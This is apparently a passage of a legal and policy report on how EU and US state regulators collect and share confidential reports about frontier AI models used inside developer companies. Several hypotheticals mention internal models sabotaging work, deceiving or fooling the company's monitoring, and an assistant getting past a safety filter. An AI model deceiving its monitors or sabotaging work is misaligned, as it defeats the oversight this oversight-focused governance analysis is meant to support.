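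With so few developers, a well-informed reader could often guess which company an anonymized notice described. Anonymity would also defeat the other main purpose of pooling, because an official can't check what a company told California against what it told the AI Office without knowing that both reports came from the same company.

Delaney and colleagues put more weight on what the developer writes in the first place. They want the developer to argue, with evidence, that a model lacks the ability, the inclination or the opportunity to cause serious harm, and to present the strongest objections to that conclusion. Under "opportunity", the developer would describe the model's permissions and the results of tests on its monitoring. They add that when a regulator has the legal authority to ask for important safety information, a company should not withhold it merely because it is confidential.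 If the developer in the earlier example had followed this guide, the official in California would have read in one document that the model worked unsupervised and that its checker missed three in ten acts of sabotage. The official would not have needed the file in Brussels.

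## The view that missing reports matter more than confidentiality

The official in California could do without the Brussels file only because the company had written both facts down. If the company had never tested its checker, or if no law had required it to report the result, no authority would have the figure to share. On this view, authorities know little about internal use mainly because companies are required to tell them little, and the rules on onward sharing are a secondary cause.

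The history of California's SB 53 gives the view some support, because amendments to it affect what information reaches the state. They removed risk assessments of internal models from public disclosure and narrowed some categories of critical safety incident to events that actually cause harm. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, they also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and exempted false statements that a developer made reasonably and in good faith.

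### Three gaps in four frameworks

Kwon and Casper make the most detailed case that the reporting itself is inadequate. In January 2026 they compared the EU AI Act (read together with the Code of Practice), California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. They looked at whether internal use triggers any duty, whether assessments keep up as a model changes, and what a regulator can find out. They found weaknesses in all three areas in every framework. They attribute these weaknesses to lawmakers borrowing from product regulation, which assumes that a company develops a product before selling it and that the danger comes from outside use.

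The first gap is unclear scope, which is plainest in the federal bill. The bill would require developers to hand over code, training data and model weights on request. But its main sanction is a ban on deploying a noncompliant system, and it defines deployment as releasing the system from the developer's custody. Kwon and Casper see no way to enforce the requirement against a company that keeps its system in-house.

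The two state laws require a large developer's safety framework to describe how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides to deploy a model or "use it extensively internally", but neither law defines "extensively". It could refer to hours of use, the number of staff or how far the company relies on the results. The word affects the internal-use summaries only indirectly, because companies must file summaries of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, extensive or not. Still, a company that decides its use is not yet extensive may put off the review, and it will then have less to summarize.

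The second gap is that companies assess their models at fixed points while the models keep changing. Suppose a developer assesses an internal model in January, then spends February training it further on the company's own code, connecting it to new tools and giving it new tasks. By March the model may be much more capable. Under the state laws, the developer sets its own criteria for when a modification is big enough to require new disclosures. If it classes each change as minor, the state learns nothing until the next summary. The Code of Practice ties updates of a model report to changes in the model, such as access to additional tools, but the company again judges whether a change is material.

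This gap also makes shared reports harder to interpret. One authority may have a description from January and another a description from March, both accurate and both about what the company calls the same model. An official who compares them could suspect the company of lying when the only difference is two months of training. Delaney and colleagues would reduce the problem by having developers file an update within 14 days whenever a change undermines their earlier argument that the model is safe.

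Kwon and Casper describe the third gap, regulators' lack of information, as circular. A regulator can demand documents only if it knows which company to ask and what to ask for, and for internal models it often knows neither. New York makes large developers register and renew every two years, which identifies the companies but not their internal models. California has no register. Regulators in other industries see much more, and earlier. For example, the US nuclear regulator keeps inspectors at the plants, and drug companies submit trial protocols before they begin testing.

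### Why a summary is not enough

When the test data stay with the company, a summary can hide how weak the evidence is. Suppose a company plants 20 acts of sabotage to test a monitoring system, and the system catches all of them. A system that misses 14% of such acts would still get a perfect score about one time in twenty. If the company had planted 1,000 acts, a system with the same chance of a perfect score would miss only 0.3%. Either way, the company could truthfully write that its monitoring "caught every attempt". An official who reads only that sentence can't tell whether the monitor might miss one act in seven or one in three hundred.

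Sending the summary to another agency would not help, because it doesn't include the number of tests. Kwon and Casper suggest building on California's confidential summaries by also requiring evaluation data and methods.

### Do the EU's duties reach a model kept inside the company?

In Europe, the dispute is about whether companies have to submit a detailed report at all, because the Code of Practice ties the model report to placing a model on the market. Kwon and Casper warn that if a model stays inside the company, the AI Office could know the company's policy and learn of any accident without knowing what the model can do.

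They also report a reading of the Act that would close much of this gap. The Act applies to a company that puts an AI system into service, which it defines to include supplying a system for the company's own use in the Union. A system is a model together with the software, tools and permissions that let it act. A model needs all of these to run experiments, so a company that uses one for research will normally have built it into a system. Recital 97, one of the explanatory statements at the start of the Act, adds that when a company builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model should count as placed on the market. On this reading, the model report would be due when internal use begins, perhaps months before any release.

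Pistillo (2025), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, sets out this argument at length and finds it more persuasive than a second argument, which stretches "placing on the market" to cover any use in the company's own business. But he calls the overall question open, and there are serious objections. The article on the Act's scope mentions "putting into service" only for systems and mentions only "placing on the market" for general-purpose models, which suggests that lawmakers may have meant to leave internal models out. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

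Recital 97 contains another objection, which Kwon and Casper do not discuss. It excludes a company's own model when the company uses it only for internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. But the next sentence adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. A regulator could argue that this cancels the exclusion for the most capable models. A company could reply that the "relevant" obligations are those that apply once a model is on the market. Recitals can guide a court's reading of the articles but cannot override them, so neither side can win on the recital alone.

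The European Commission's interpretation falls between these positions. According to its *General FAQ*, a company's internal use of a model can count as placing it on the market if that use is essential to something the company supplies to outsiders or affects the rights of people in the Union. The law firm Freshfields lists this among the Commission's examples, alongside ordinary ones such as cloud access and downloads. The guidelines behind the FAQ are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the matter. But the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, and since 2 August 2026 that enforcement can include fines.

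If an unreleased model writes most of the code for a company's next public model, the Commission could call that work essential to the product. The company might answer that its engineers could have written the code themselves, but this becomes less convincing the more the company relies on the model.

The company might also claim the Act's exemption for models that it develops and uses solely for scientific research. Pistillo reads this exemption narrowly, borrowing a distinction from EU chemicals law between small, controlled experiments and research aimed at a product. A small model that researchers train to misbehave so that they can study it would probably qualify, but a model that makes commercial training runs more efficient would not. He accepts that the line is blurred, since a general finding may end up in the company's next product.

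Whether the Act applies also depends on where the model is used. A developer in California could let only its staff in the United States use the model. Pistillo argues that use by staff in a European office could bring a system under the Act, and that their use of its output alone might be enough. How courts will interpret "in the Union" is unclear.

If the narrow reading prevails, the AI Office would receive reports on many models late. Pistillo cites METR's finding that companies' best internal models were on average about two months ahead of their best public ones. Delaney and colleagues note that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before releasing it. If a company put such a model on the European market, the AI Office would get a report, but too late to supervise the model's internal use. The office might never get a report on a model that didn't reach that market.

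The office may at least learn that the model exists. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will pass 10^25 training operations, the level at which the Act presumes systemic risk, according to a European Commission FAQ. But the FAQ refers elsewhere to notifying models "to be placed on the EU market", so a company might argue that it need not notify the Commission of a model it intends to keep in-house.

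### What a fuller report would contain

Better reporting requires someone to decide what companies should report. Charnock and colleagues propose four categories of disclosure, each with questions for the developer. They would publish a general account and give sensitive details to regulators or trusted reviewers. The table gives examples from their proposal.

| Category | Sample question | Suitable for the public | For regulators or trusted reviewers |
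|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How do internal models' abilities differ from those of public models, for example in hacking? | Relative or rounded figures; related models, after a short delay | Detailed computing figures; related models at once |
| Usage | Do models work without human steering for seconds, minutes, hours or days? | General kinds of task | Where models work in the training process, and how independently |
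| Safety mitigations | Has the company tested whether a model can consistently fool its monitors? | General or redacted account of safeguards | Details of the monitoring and how staff tested it |
| Governance | Which internal uses does the company prohibit? | General policies | Who has access; details of audits |

Charnock and colleagues prioritise four questions for companies that can't answer everything. The first three are which worrying behaviours the company watches for and how it plans to respond, how its internal models differ from its public ones, and what safeguards it has. The fourth is what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and by what method. In the earlier example of the unsupervised model, California would have learned from the fourth answer that no human checked the changes, but not how often the automated checker failed.

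They recommend a new report every 90 days, or sooner if internal use changes significantly. They prefer this to adding a section to the document a company publishes with each new model, because internal work unconnected to a release might then go unreported.

The proposal could also make some onward sharing unnecessary. Charnock and colleagues point out that a developer who must already prepare information on serious incidents for the AI Office could give the same information to California and New York at little extra cost, and neither state would need permission from Brussels to receive it. But direct filing works only for authorities that can require a report or persuade a company to send one, and the company still decides how to word each version.

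Longer reports are not necessarily accurate. Charnock and colleagues concede that a developer could understate its risks if nobody outside can check, and they point to METR's work inside four companies as one way to check. They acknowledge that companies might treat their list as a maximum. They chose their priorities by judging benefits and burdens, and did not test whether officials make better decisions with the answers.

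### What sharing can still add

The claim that the state summaries are thin is based on what the law requires, and companies may file more than that. In August 2026, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, Cal OES's page for developers, did not describe the summaries the emergency office had received. By then, a developer on the default three-month schedule would have had to file two. Anthropic publishes risk reports detailed enough that Delaney and colleagues drew on them for their guide, so its confidential summaries could be more detailed than the law requires, while other companies' summaries might be a single page.

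If the summaries are thin, collecting more of them will help only when they differ. Suppose a company leaves a failed test out of a filing half the time. If it drafts filings for three states independently, all three will omit the failure one time in eight. If one team sends all three states the same text, all three will omit it half the time, and an official with three copies will know no more than one with a single copy. The official may feel more confident, though, because the copies agree. A common format like the one Delaney and colleagues propose could make each filing fuller, but it would also make the filings more alike.

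Comparing documents is more useful when they are required to cover different things. The Code requires the model report on a released model to outline how the company plans to develop it over the next six months, including with the help of other AI models. Suppose a company reports in Brussels that an unnamed internal model will generate training data, but mentions only help with coding in its summary for California. The company may have changed its plans, or may have left the work out because it saw no catastrophic risk in it. Either way, an official who has seen both documents can ask the company about the difference.

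A thin summary can also help an authority with stronger powers. Kwon and Casper observe that the EU's rules let regulators request additional documentation, but that these powers go unused if regulators don't know what to request. Regulators could learn from a few lines in a California summary that the model exists, what it does and perhaps that engineers in the company's Dublin office use it. The last detail would be directly relevant to whether the Act applies. The third gap is therefore partly an argument for sharing, even though the summary contains no test data.

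Lawmakers also cannot safely improve the reports first and leave the sharing rules for later. The additions that Kwon and Casper, and Charnock and colleagues, want, such as evaluation data and the results of attacks on a company's monitoring, are among the most useful things a thief could steal. A state that collects them will need to know from the first filing which other authorities may see them.

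## What EU law lets the AI Office and national authorities exchange

The European Union set rules on who may see confidential files before most of those files arrived. The AI Act's confidentiality rule, Article 78, has applied since 2 August 2025, when the duties of general-purpose model developers also began. The Act's general start date is a year later, but Article 113 lists Article 78 among the exceptions, as shown in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the amended Act.

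The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026, rewrote much of Article 75 but did not change Article 78. Article 75 divides the supervision of AI systems between the AI Office and the market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that enforce the Act. Under the two articles, the AI Office is fairly free to share information within the EU but has to share little of it, and least about models that stay inside the company that built them.

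### Article 78, paragraph by paragraph

Paragraph 1 of Article 78 binds the Commission, the national authorities, the bodies that certify products and everyone else involved in applying the Act. Mishcon de Reya's copy of the text, *Article 78 Confidentiality*, lists what they must protect: trade secrets (including source code), public and national security, criminal and administrative proceedings, classified information, and the enforcement of the Act. An authority may therefore restrict access to a file to protect its own work as well as the company's secrets. For example, the AI Office would have good reason not to tell 27 governments about a surprise inspection it was planning.

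According to the recital that explains the article, confidentiality is meant to ensure "trustful and constructive cooperation" between EU and national authorities. On this account, officials will share files more readily if they know the recipient must keep them secret.

Under paragraph 2, authorities may request only data that are strictly necessary for assessing the risk of AI systems and exercising their powers. They must protect the data with adequate cybersecurity and delete them once they no longer need them. Deletion is sensible, given that other regulators have lost files, but it makes some of a developer's statements harder to compare over time. For example, if the AI Office finishes assessing a model in 2027 and deletes the developer's account of its monitoring, it can't check that account if the developer tells California in 2028 that the same monitoring is new. The necessity test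 probably also applies when one authority asks another for a file, so a national authority could not request everything the AI Office has on internal use just to be well informed.

Paragraph 3 requires consultation before disclosure in a narrow set of cases. It applies when police, border, immigration or asylum authorities use high-risk systems for biometrics, law enforcement or migration, and disclosure would jeopardise public and national security. An authority must then consult the national authority that supplied the information, and the user of the system, before disclosing it. Neither can block disclosure under this rule, so it is weaker than originator consent. The rule will hardly ever cover a developer's research model. But it helps an official who wants to share an ordinary report, because it suggests that lawmakers could have required consultation elsewhere and chose not to.

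Article 78(4) matters most for onward sharing because it keeps the preceding paragraphs from affecting authorities' rights or obligations to exchange information and issue warnings, including across borders. If another provision allows the AI Office to send a file to an authority in Madrid, the developer cannot use Article 78 to stop it. An official in Brussels is therefore better placed to share reports than one in California's emergency office, whose statute neither permits nor forbids sharing an internal-use summary.

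But paragraph 4 only preserves rights that exist elsewhere. An official could argue that the EU's general principle of loyal cooperation between its institutions and member states provides one, but it is safer to rely on a provision that names the information and the recipient. Most of those provisions are in Article 75 and the new Article 75a.

### Sending reports outside the EU

Paragraph 5 sets stricter terms for foreign governments. The Commission and the member states may exchange confidential information with a third country's regulatory authorities only if the exchange is necessary, is consistent with international and trade agreements, and they have concluded a confidentiality arrangement with that country that guarantees adequate protection. Before sending a model report to London, Washington, Tokyo or Ottawa, the Commission would have to show that such an arrangement exists and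 covers AI files. A joint statement about cooperation on AI safety or common membership of the network of security institutes would not be enough unless the terms guaranteed confidentiality.

Even an arrangement might not be enough, because paragraph 5 covers only "regulatory authorities", and the UK AISI and its US counterpart have no regulatory powers. A lawyer could argue that an institute inside a government department shares in the department's regulatory role, but the plainer reading would favor a developer that objected. New York's Department of Financial Services is clearly a regulator. California's Office of Emergency Services has weaker powers, so its status is less certain. It is also unclear whether an arrangement with the US federal government would cover a state agency.

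A court would probably not read the reference to cross-border cooperation in paragraph 4 as letting authorities avoid these conditions, because paragraph 5 would then have almost no effect. A warning that contains no confidential information needs no arrangement. For example, the AI Office could tell a foreign government what kind of server a company's agents had attacked, provided it first removed anything the developer had told it in confidence.

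Member states can conclude arrangements of their own. This helps little with frontier models, because the Commission holds most of the files.

### What the AI Office must pass to national authorities

The European Commission alone supervises general-purpose models. *Article 75*, in the Commission's online copy of the consolidated text, also makes the AI Office exclusively competent for an AI system if the same company or corporate group developed both the model and the system. The same applies if the system is, or forms part of, a very large online platform or search engine.

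National authorities still supervise several kinds of AI system even when one company built both the model and the system. These include AI in regulated products such as medical devices, AI in critical infrastructure, and certain systems that financial institutions provide. National authorities also supervise most organisations that use a system they didn't build. If a French hospital uses an office assistant that a US developer built on its own model, the French authority supervises the hospital and the AI Office supervises the developer. A company that uses its own model for its own research is both developer and user. If the Act covers that work at all, the AI Office will normally be the only supervisor.

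The AI Office's duties to keep national authorities informed come from Articles 75 and 75a of the Act. The Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), added Article 75a. All rows of the table except the last concern systems under the AI Office's exclusive competence.

| What a national authority receives | When | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant information about a serious incident | Promptly after the provider of a high-risk system reports it to the AI Office | Goes to one state, where the provider or its legal representative is |
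| Copy of a request for information | When the AI Office questions a company | Goes to one state, and contains the questions but not the answers |
| Notice of an inspection | Before the AI Office carries it out | Goes to one state |
| Notice of a planned ban, restriction, withdrawal or recall | Before the AI Office decides | Goes to the authority for the affected market |
| Information from monitoring | After the AI Office has monitored compliance with the help of appointed experts | Goes to "relevant" authorities, which the Act does not define |
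| Progress updates on a case | After the authority has asked the AI Office to look into a company and the AI Office has agreed | No confidential information |
| Information about a general-purpose model | Within 30 days of a reasoned request | Only for an investigation of a high-risk system |

The incident rule is narrow. If a developer has its legal representative in Dublin and its recruitment system causes a serious incident in Portugal, the AI Office must inform the Irish authority. Article 78 allows it to tell the Portuguese authority too, but Article 75 does not require it to. For incidents involving a model with systemic risk, Article 55 separately requires the developer to report to the AI Office and, "as appropriate", to national authorities.

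An authority that suspects wrongdoing can ask the AI Office to investigate, but it must already have enough information to name the company, describe the facts and the provisions that may have been broken, and give well-founded reasons for its suspicion. The AI Office then has up to four months to confirm that it will use its powers or explain why it won't. If it goes ahead, it must report major developments and the outcome "without disclosing any confidential information". According to the European Parliament and Council, major developments include opening proceedings, imposing a fine or taking a system off the market. The authority would learn about a fine, which the AI Office has to publish anyway, but might not learn which test result led to it.

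Under the monitoring rule, the AI Office may appoint outside experts and auditors, or borrow investigators from national authorities, and it must share the resulting information with the relevant authorities. A national authority could argue that this duty entitles it to the evidence itself. A company could reply that the duty covers only monitoring in which the appointed experts took part, and that an authority with no power over the system isn't "relevant". In any case, the borrowed investigators would have seen the material first-hand, as would a national authority that inspected a company's premises on the AI Office's behalf.

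### Limits on use

Unlike the reporting sections of the US state laws, Article 75a expressly limits authorities' use of information collected under it to the purposes of the AI Act. This limit would also bind a national authority that received the AI Office's monitoring results.

A recital to the Omnibus applies a similar limit inside the Commission, which enforces both the AI Act and the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Officials may use information obtained under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees, so originator consent applies even between two teams of the same institution. Suppose a search company tells the AI Office that its assistant often gets past the filter meant to block dangerous instructions. The officials who supervise the search engine may discuss the risk with the AI Office, but they would need the company's permission to use its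 statement as evidence. A recital has less force than an article, though a company's lawyers would surely cite this one.

The Omnibus widened access for national bodies that protect fundamental rights by removing a restriction to certain high-risk uses. These bodies may now obtain any information that a market surveillance authority created or keeps under the Act, if they need it for their work, and they remain subject to Article 78. The amended article does not explain how this access fits with the purpose limit in Article 75a, or whether it covers the AI Office's own files. An equality body could at least argue that it covers them, because the Omnibus gives the AI Office the powers of a market surveillance authority.

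### Why the 30-day request rarely reaches a research model

Of the channels in the table, only the reasoned request expressly covers information about a general-purpose model. Suppose a German firm sells a recruitment tool built on a US developer's released model, and the German authority suspects that the tool discriminates. If the authority asks the developer how it trained the model and cannot get the information, it may send the AI Office a reasoned request. The AI Office must then supply whatever it considers relevant to the tool's compliance without delay, and within 30 days.

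The authority might instead want to know about an unreleased model that the developer uses only to design its next one. The request must concern a high-risk system, and the Act's list of high-risk uses does not include automating a company's own research. The authority must also be investigating that system, but the AI Office has exclusive competence over most systems that a developer builds on its own model. No other firm has built a product on the model, because the developer has not released it. The authority must also have made all appropriate efforts to obtain the information, which is difficult if it doesn't know that the model exists.

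The German authority might still learn that the unreleased research model exists. If that model generated some of the released model's training data, the AI Office could consider this relevant to whether the recruitment tool discriminates, and share it. The authority would then also know what the research model contributed, but probably not how the developer monitors it.

Article 75 already applies, but the rules for high-risk systems start on 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. They will generally not cover a system already on the market by then unless its design changes significantly. Until December 2027, national authorities have no high-risk requirements to enforce, so they have little reason to make a request. The same delay affects the duty to pass on incidents involving high-risk systems.

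### Documents about models

The duties in Article 75a concern systems, so they do not cover what the AI Office learns purely as a supervisor of models. Some of that information comes through the European Union's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025), under which signatories keep technical documentation on each model they place on the market and give the AI Office the parts it needs on request. They must supply the current version and keep earlier ones for ten years after the model reaches the market.

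The AI Office can make such a request on behalf of a national authority if the authority strictly needs the information for its supervisory tasks. The European Union gives one example, a high-risk system whose provider did not make the underlying model, but introduces it with "in particular", so other supervisory tasks could also justify a request. The authority has to go through the AI Office, however. The company also doesn't have to have the documentation ready, or file a model report, until it places the model on the market.

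The AI Office can learn much more by testing a model. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets procedural rules for dealing with model providers, the Commission may request access to the source code, weights and hosting infrastructure of a model it is evaluating. It may ask for every level of access that the company's own employees have, and it may make the company switch off logging that would show what the evaluators did. If the Act applies to a monitored model, the office could therefore examine that model directly rather than depend on the developer's description of the monitoring.

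None of the regulation's fifteen articles provides for sending the results to national authorities. The Commission may not disclose business secrets that it obtained for proceedings against a model provider unless the regulation or the AI Act allows it. That exception presumably still allows the 30-day request. Outside experts who evaluate a model for the Commission could know far more about it than the government of the country where they work. They must follow Article 78 and maintain their own security protocols, and the Commission can dismiss an expert who fails to protect a company's secrets.

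### Can companies use secrecy to obstruct scrutiny?

Gauci argues in *Secrecy Without Oversight*, an article on the University of Oxford's law faculty blog, that Article 78 favours companies over their supervisors. An authority may request only what is strictly necessary, a standard the Act does not define, while a company can call something a trade secret with little evidence. Authorities may then have to litigate before they can see a document. He adds that the Act does not distinguish between publishing a secret and showing it to a regulator that must keep it, although EU competition law has developed ways to give regulators such access.

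Gauci quotes Article 78 as requiring that protection "must not prevent or hinder effective enforcement", but the enacted article does not contain those words. Paragraph 1 restricts what authorities do with information they have obtained and gives companies no right to refuse a request. Paragraph 4, which he does not discuss, partly draws the distinction he finds missing. It lets authorities exchange information, while paragraph 1 still binds whoever receives it.

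Gauci worries mainly about an earlier stage, when a company gives the authority a redacted document or nothing at all. Paragraph 4 doesn't help there, because the AI Office can't pass on pages it never received. When an authority asks for more, the company can also argue that the information isn't strictly necessary. Gauci relies on *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a February 2025 data-protection ruling by the EU's Court of Justice. He reads it to mean that only authorities and courts can decide whether the law protects a piece of information, however the company labels it. Courts may well take the same approach to the AI Act, but the question hasn't come up in the cases he discusses.

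Gauci wrote before the changes of July 2026, which provide part of what he wanted. He proposed giving companies 30 days to substantiate a claim of confidentiality. Under its procedural rules, the European Commission may set a deadline for a company to justify its claims document by document, produce a redacted version and describe what it has removed. If the company does not comply, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential. The Commission may also reject a claim or find an overriding interest in disclosure. The company then has a week to object before the Commission can order disclosure by a reasoned decision.

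For AI systems, the Omnibus allows the AI Office to enter a company's premises in the EU, copy its records and fine it for incomplete or misleading answers. These powers make it much riskier for a company to use secrecy to obstruct the AI Office. They are less help to a national authority running its own investigation, because the new procedures bind only the Commission.

### One supervisor or 27

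The European Commission said it wanted central supervision "to reduce governance fragmentation for developers". A company that builds products on its own models now deals with one supervisor for most of those products. Without central supervision, it might have dealt with an authority in each member state.

Centralisation can also bring information together. The office that reads the model report now also receives incident reports on the developer's own high-risk systems and can inspect those systems. If a developer described its monitoring as reliable in the model report and an inspection showed otherwise, the same officials could notice the contradiction without needing a sharing provision.

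National authorities will hear less directly from residents, who can now take complaints about these systems to the AI Office. The Office has opened three complaint routes under its exclusive competence, according to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*. Information also flows more freely to Brussels than from it. National authorities must cooperate actively with the AI Office, and if they find that a system breaks the rules beyond their own borders, they must report their findings to the Commission and every other member state. The AI Office has no equally explicit duty to inform all 27 member states. However, a member state could argue that the Office must do so, citing a recital to the Omnibus that gives it the same responsibilities as a market surveillance authority.

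When the AI Office doesn't share information, the effect depends on what a national authority could have done with it. The authority could do little about a model that a company uses only for research, because it has no power to supervise the developer. Not sharing matters more for systems that remain under national supervision. An authority responsible for AI in power grids would want to know if the AI Office had found a flaw in a model that several grid operators use, but it might not know enough to send a reasoned request. Article 78 would let the AI Office warn the authority, but the Office's staff would have to think of doing so.

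Within the EU, confidentiality is a minor reason why authorities know little about internally used models. The AI Office needs this information most, and if it lacks it, that is because developers did not have to report it or the AI Office did not ask for it. Confidentiality limits sharing with authorities outside the EU much more. To compare a model report with California's internal-use summary, an official in Brussels would need a suitable arrangement to send the report and California's cooperation to receive the summary.

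Central supervision also depends on one office's capacity. If its staff overlook a passage about an internal model, no national authority is likely to have the document and catch the mistake. The Omnibus requires adequate resources for the AI Office, subject to the EU's budget procedure, and the Commission must evaluate by 2 August 2028 whether the office has enough powers and resources. By then, national authorities will have had only eight months to investigate high-risk systems and learn what they can obtain through the 30-day request.

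## What US state and federal law allows

American officials have no general provision like the EU article that preserves authorities' right to exchange information. Each state law has its own provision for sharing named documents, and those in California and Illinois do not cover the internal-use summary. New York's does, but it takes effect only on 1 January 2027, so until then no state authority has express power to share an internal-use summary.

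### California's section 22757.13

California's rules are in section 22757.13 of its Business and Professions Code, which the legal database Counsel Stack reproduces. Under subdivision (e), the attorney general or the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) may send incident reports and reports from covered employees to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or "appropriate state agencies". A covered employee is someone whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Officials must first "strongly consider" any risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity or national security, but they don't have to get the developer's permission or notify it.

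Kwon and Casper read this power more broadly. In a passage about internal-use summaries, they write that Californian officials may transmit "reports" to these recipients, which suggests that the summaries are included. The law's wording suggests that they are not. Subdivision (f), on public records, lists incident reports, employees' reports and reports of internal-use assessments. The subdivision just before it lists only incident reports and employees' reports, and legislators probably intended the difference. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's September 2025 analysis for legislators, *SB 53 (Wiener)*, also describes the sharing power as covering only those two types.

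The need-to-know limit in subdivision (b) covers "any reports related to internal use of frontier models", which could include more than the summaries. An incident report must state whether the incident was associated with internal use, and if it was, the report is, in ordinary English, related to internal use. So is an engineer's warning about an unreleased model. On this reading, both the need-to-know limit and the sharing provision apply to the incident reports that matter most here. An official can comply with both by sending the report only to people at the other agency who have a specific need for it.

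A developer would rarely have reason to argue that the limit covers only the summaries, because that narrower reading gives its incident reports less protection. The reading has some support, since the rest of subdivision (b) is about the summaries.

### Why silence is not a ban

Courts often infer that legislators left something off a list on purpose, but they will not do so if other parts of the law indicate otherwise.

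Under California's general public records law, an agency can share an exempt record with another governmental agency and still withhold it from the public, provided the receiving agency agrees to treat it as confidential. Public.Law's *Government Code section 7921.505* lists this among the exceptions to the rule that an agency ordinarily can't withhold a record it has already shown to one member of the public. Only people whom the head of the receiving agency has authorised in writing may obtain the information, and that agency may use it only for purposes "consistent with existing law".

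If Cal OES shared summaries, this exception would let it still refuse a newspaper's later request for them. The exception does not itself authorize the sharing, but it would have little use if agencies could share an exempt record only under a clause that named it.

The exception also suggests a way to satisfy the need-to-know limit. If Cal OES wanted a specialist at the state's Department of Technology to read a summary, the department would first agree in writing to keep it confidential. The department's director would then authorise the specialist by name, and Cal OES would record why she needs the summary and send it to her alone. These steps would make it hard for a developer to claim that Cal OES had been careless, though the developer could still object that the office lacked the power to send the summary.

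In *Ardon v. City of Los Angeles*, the city had accidentally given a litigant privileged documents in response to a records request. The California Supreme Court decided that only an intentional disclosure waives the protection. It was interpreting an earlier version of the same rule, so a summary that Cal OES emailed to the wrong address would probably stay exempt.

The argument for sharing within the state is stronger. Only the attorney general can sue a developer for penalties under SB 53, including for a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk. A developer could make such a statement in an internal-use summary. If Cal OES could never show the summary to the attorney general, the only official who can sue would not see the evidence. It's hard to believe the Legislature intended this, and a lawyer preparing such a case plainly has a specific need to know.

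That argument does not help much with a federal agency, which cannot enforce SB 53, and it does not help with a regulator abroad. Subdivision (e) doesn't mention foreign authorities even for incident reports, although SB 53 uses wider language elsewhere. When an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell "an authority" appropriate to the incident. If the people at risk were in Canada, that could mean the Canadian police. No equivalent phrase lets Cal OES share what it knows with them.

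Cal OES has some ways around this problem. If a summary mentions that an internal model has repeatedly deceived the company's monitoring system during ordinary work, and this shows materially increased catastrophic risk, the deception is a critical safety incident. The developer must then file a separate incident report with the state, which Cal OES may send to the federal government. Cal OES could also ask the developer to consent to sharing the summary, or to send a copy directly to the federal agency. A developer that already works with that agency might well agree, but one with something to hide probably would not, unless refusing looked worse.

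### Do "state agencies" include other states' agencies?

If a report reveals a danger to people in Texas, a California official might want to warn a Texas agency. Whether subdivision (e) allows this depends on the meaning of "appropriate state agencies", which the definitions in AGORA's copy of SB 53 do not explain.

"State agency" probably means one of California's own agencies, as it normally does in a Californian statute. Here the phrase appears beside California's Legislature and Governor. The drafters also named the federal government separately, which suggests that they would have named other states if they had wanted to include them. The text could be read more broadly because it does not say "agencies of this state", and an incident involving a frontier model will seldom affect only California. But these arguments are a weak basis for sharing a report with another state, since the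 official who did so could be accused of leaking a trade secret.

Illinois law is clearer. Its sharing provision nearly copies California's but refers to "appropriate State agencies", with a capital S. The Illinois General Assembly also capitalises "State" elsewhere in the Act when it means Illinois, as in a rule about operating a model "in this State", so a California agency would have trouble qualifying under the provision.

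The public-records exception is broader than the sharing provision because it refers to "a governmental agency" without requiring that the agency be Californian. If Cal OES otherwise has the power to share a document, an agency in New York or even the UK could arguably receive it by promising to keep it confidential, and the document would stay exempt in California. However, it is again hard to identify what would give Cal OES that power.

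### Illinois and New York

Illinois and New York both started from California's text, but New York widened the provision on sharing reports and Illinois narrowed it. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois Act on 6 July 2026, according to WTTW's *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026). New York's provision had become law that March, so the Illinois drafters could have copied it. Instead, they kept California's version and left out employees' reports.

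The table sets these provisions beside New York's, which is in the New York State Senate's *§ 1422. Reporting* (2026).

| State | Document | Recipients the law names | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Incident report; covered employee's report | Legislature, Governor, federal government, appropriate state agencies | Officials must strongly consider risks to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security |
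| California | Internal-use summary | None | Only personnel with a specific need to know may have access |
| Illinois | Incident report | General Assembly, Governor, federal government, appropriate State agencies | Officials must strongly consider the same risks |
| Illinois | Covered employee's report | None | Exempt from public-records requests |
| Illinois | Internal-use summary | None | Only personnel with a specific need to know may have access |
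| New York | Incident report; internal-use summary | Other governmental entities, with a duty to consider the attorney general | The office may consider the same risks, at its discretion; only authorised personnel may have access to reports on internal use |

Illinois will probably restrict the sharing of internal-use summaries less in practice than its row in the table suggests. Developers send the summary to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, but the need-to-know limit applies to "the Agency and the Attorney General". The attorney general can only limit access to a document that their office holds. Illinois legislators therefore seem to have assumed that the agency would share summaries with the attorney general, even though no clause provides for this. An official in California could cite this as a sign that legislators who copied the Californian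 text did not think it banned sharing just because it doesn't mention it. However, a later law in another state is poor evidence of what California's Legislature meant.

Illinois has less need of a provision for sharing incident reports, because developers must file them with the agency and the attorney general at the same time. The bill, as the state Senate passed it, also requires each large developer to name a contact person to answer questions about the Act from the agency "or other governmental entities". A regulator in another state could therefore question the developer directly, without needing any document from Illinois. But the regulator would first have to ask the agency for the contact details, because the state's published list of developers omits them.

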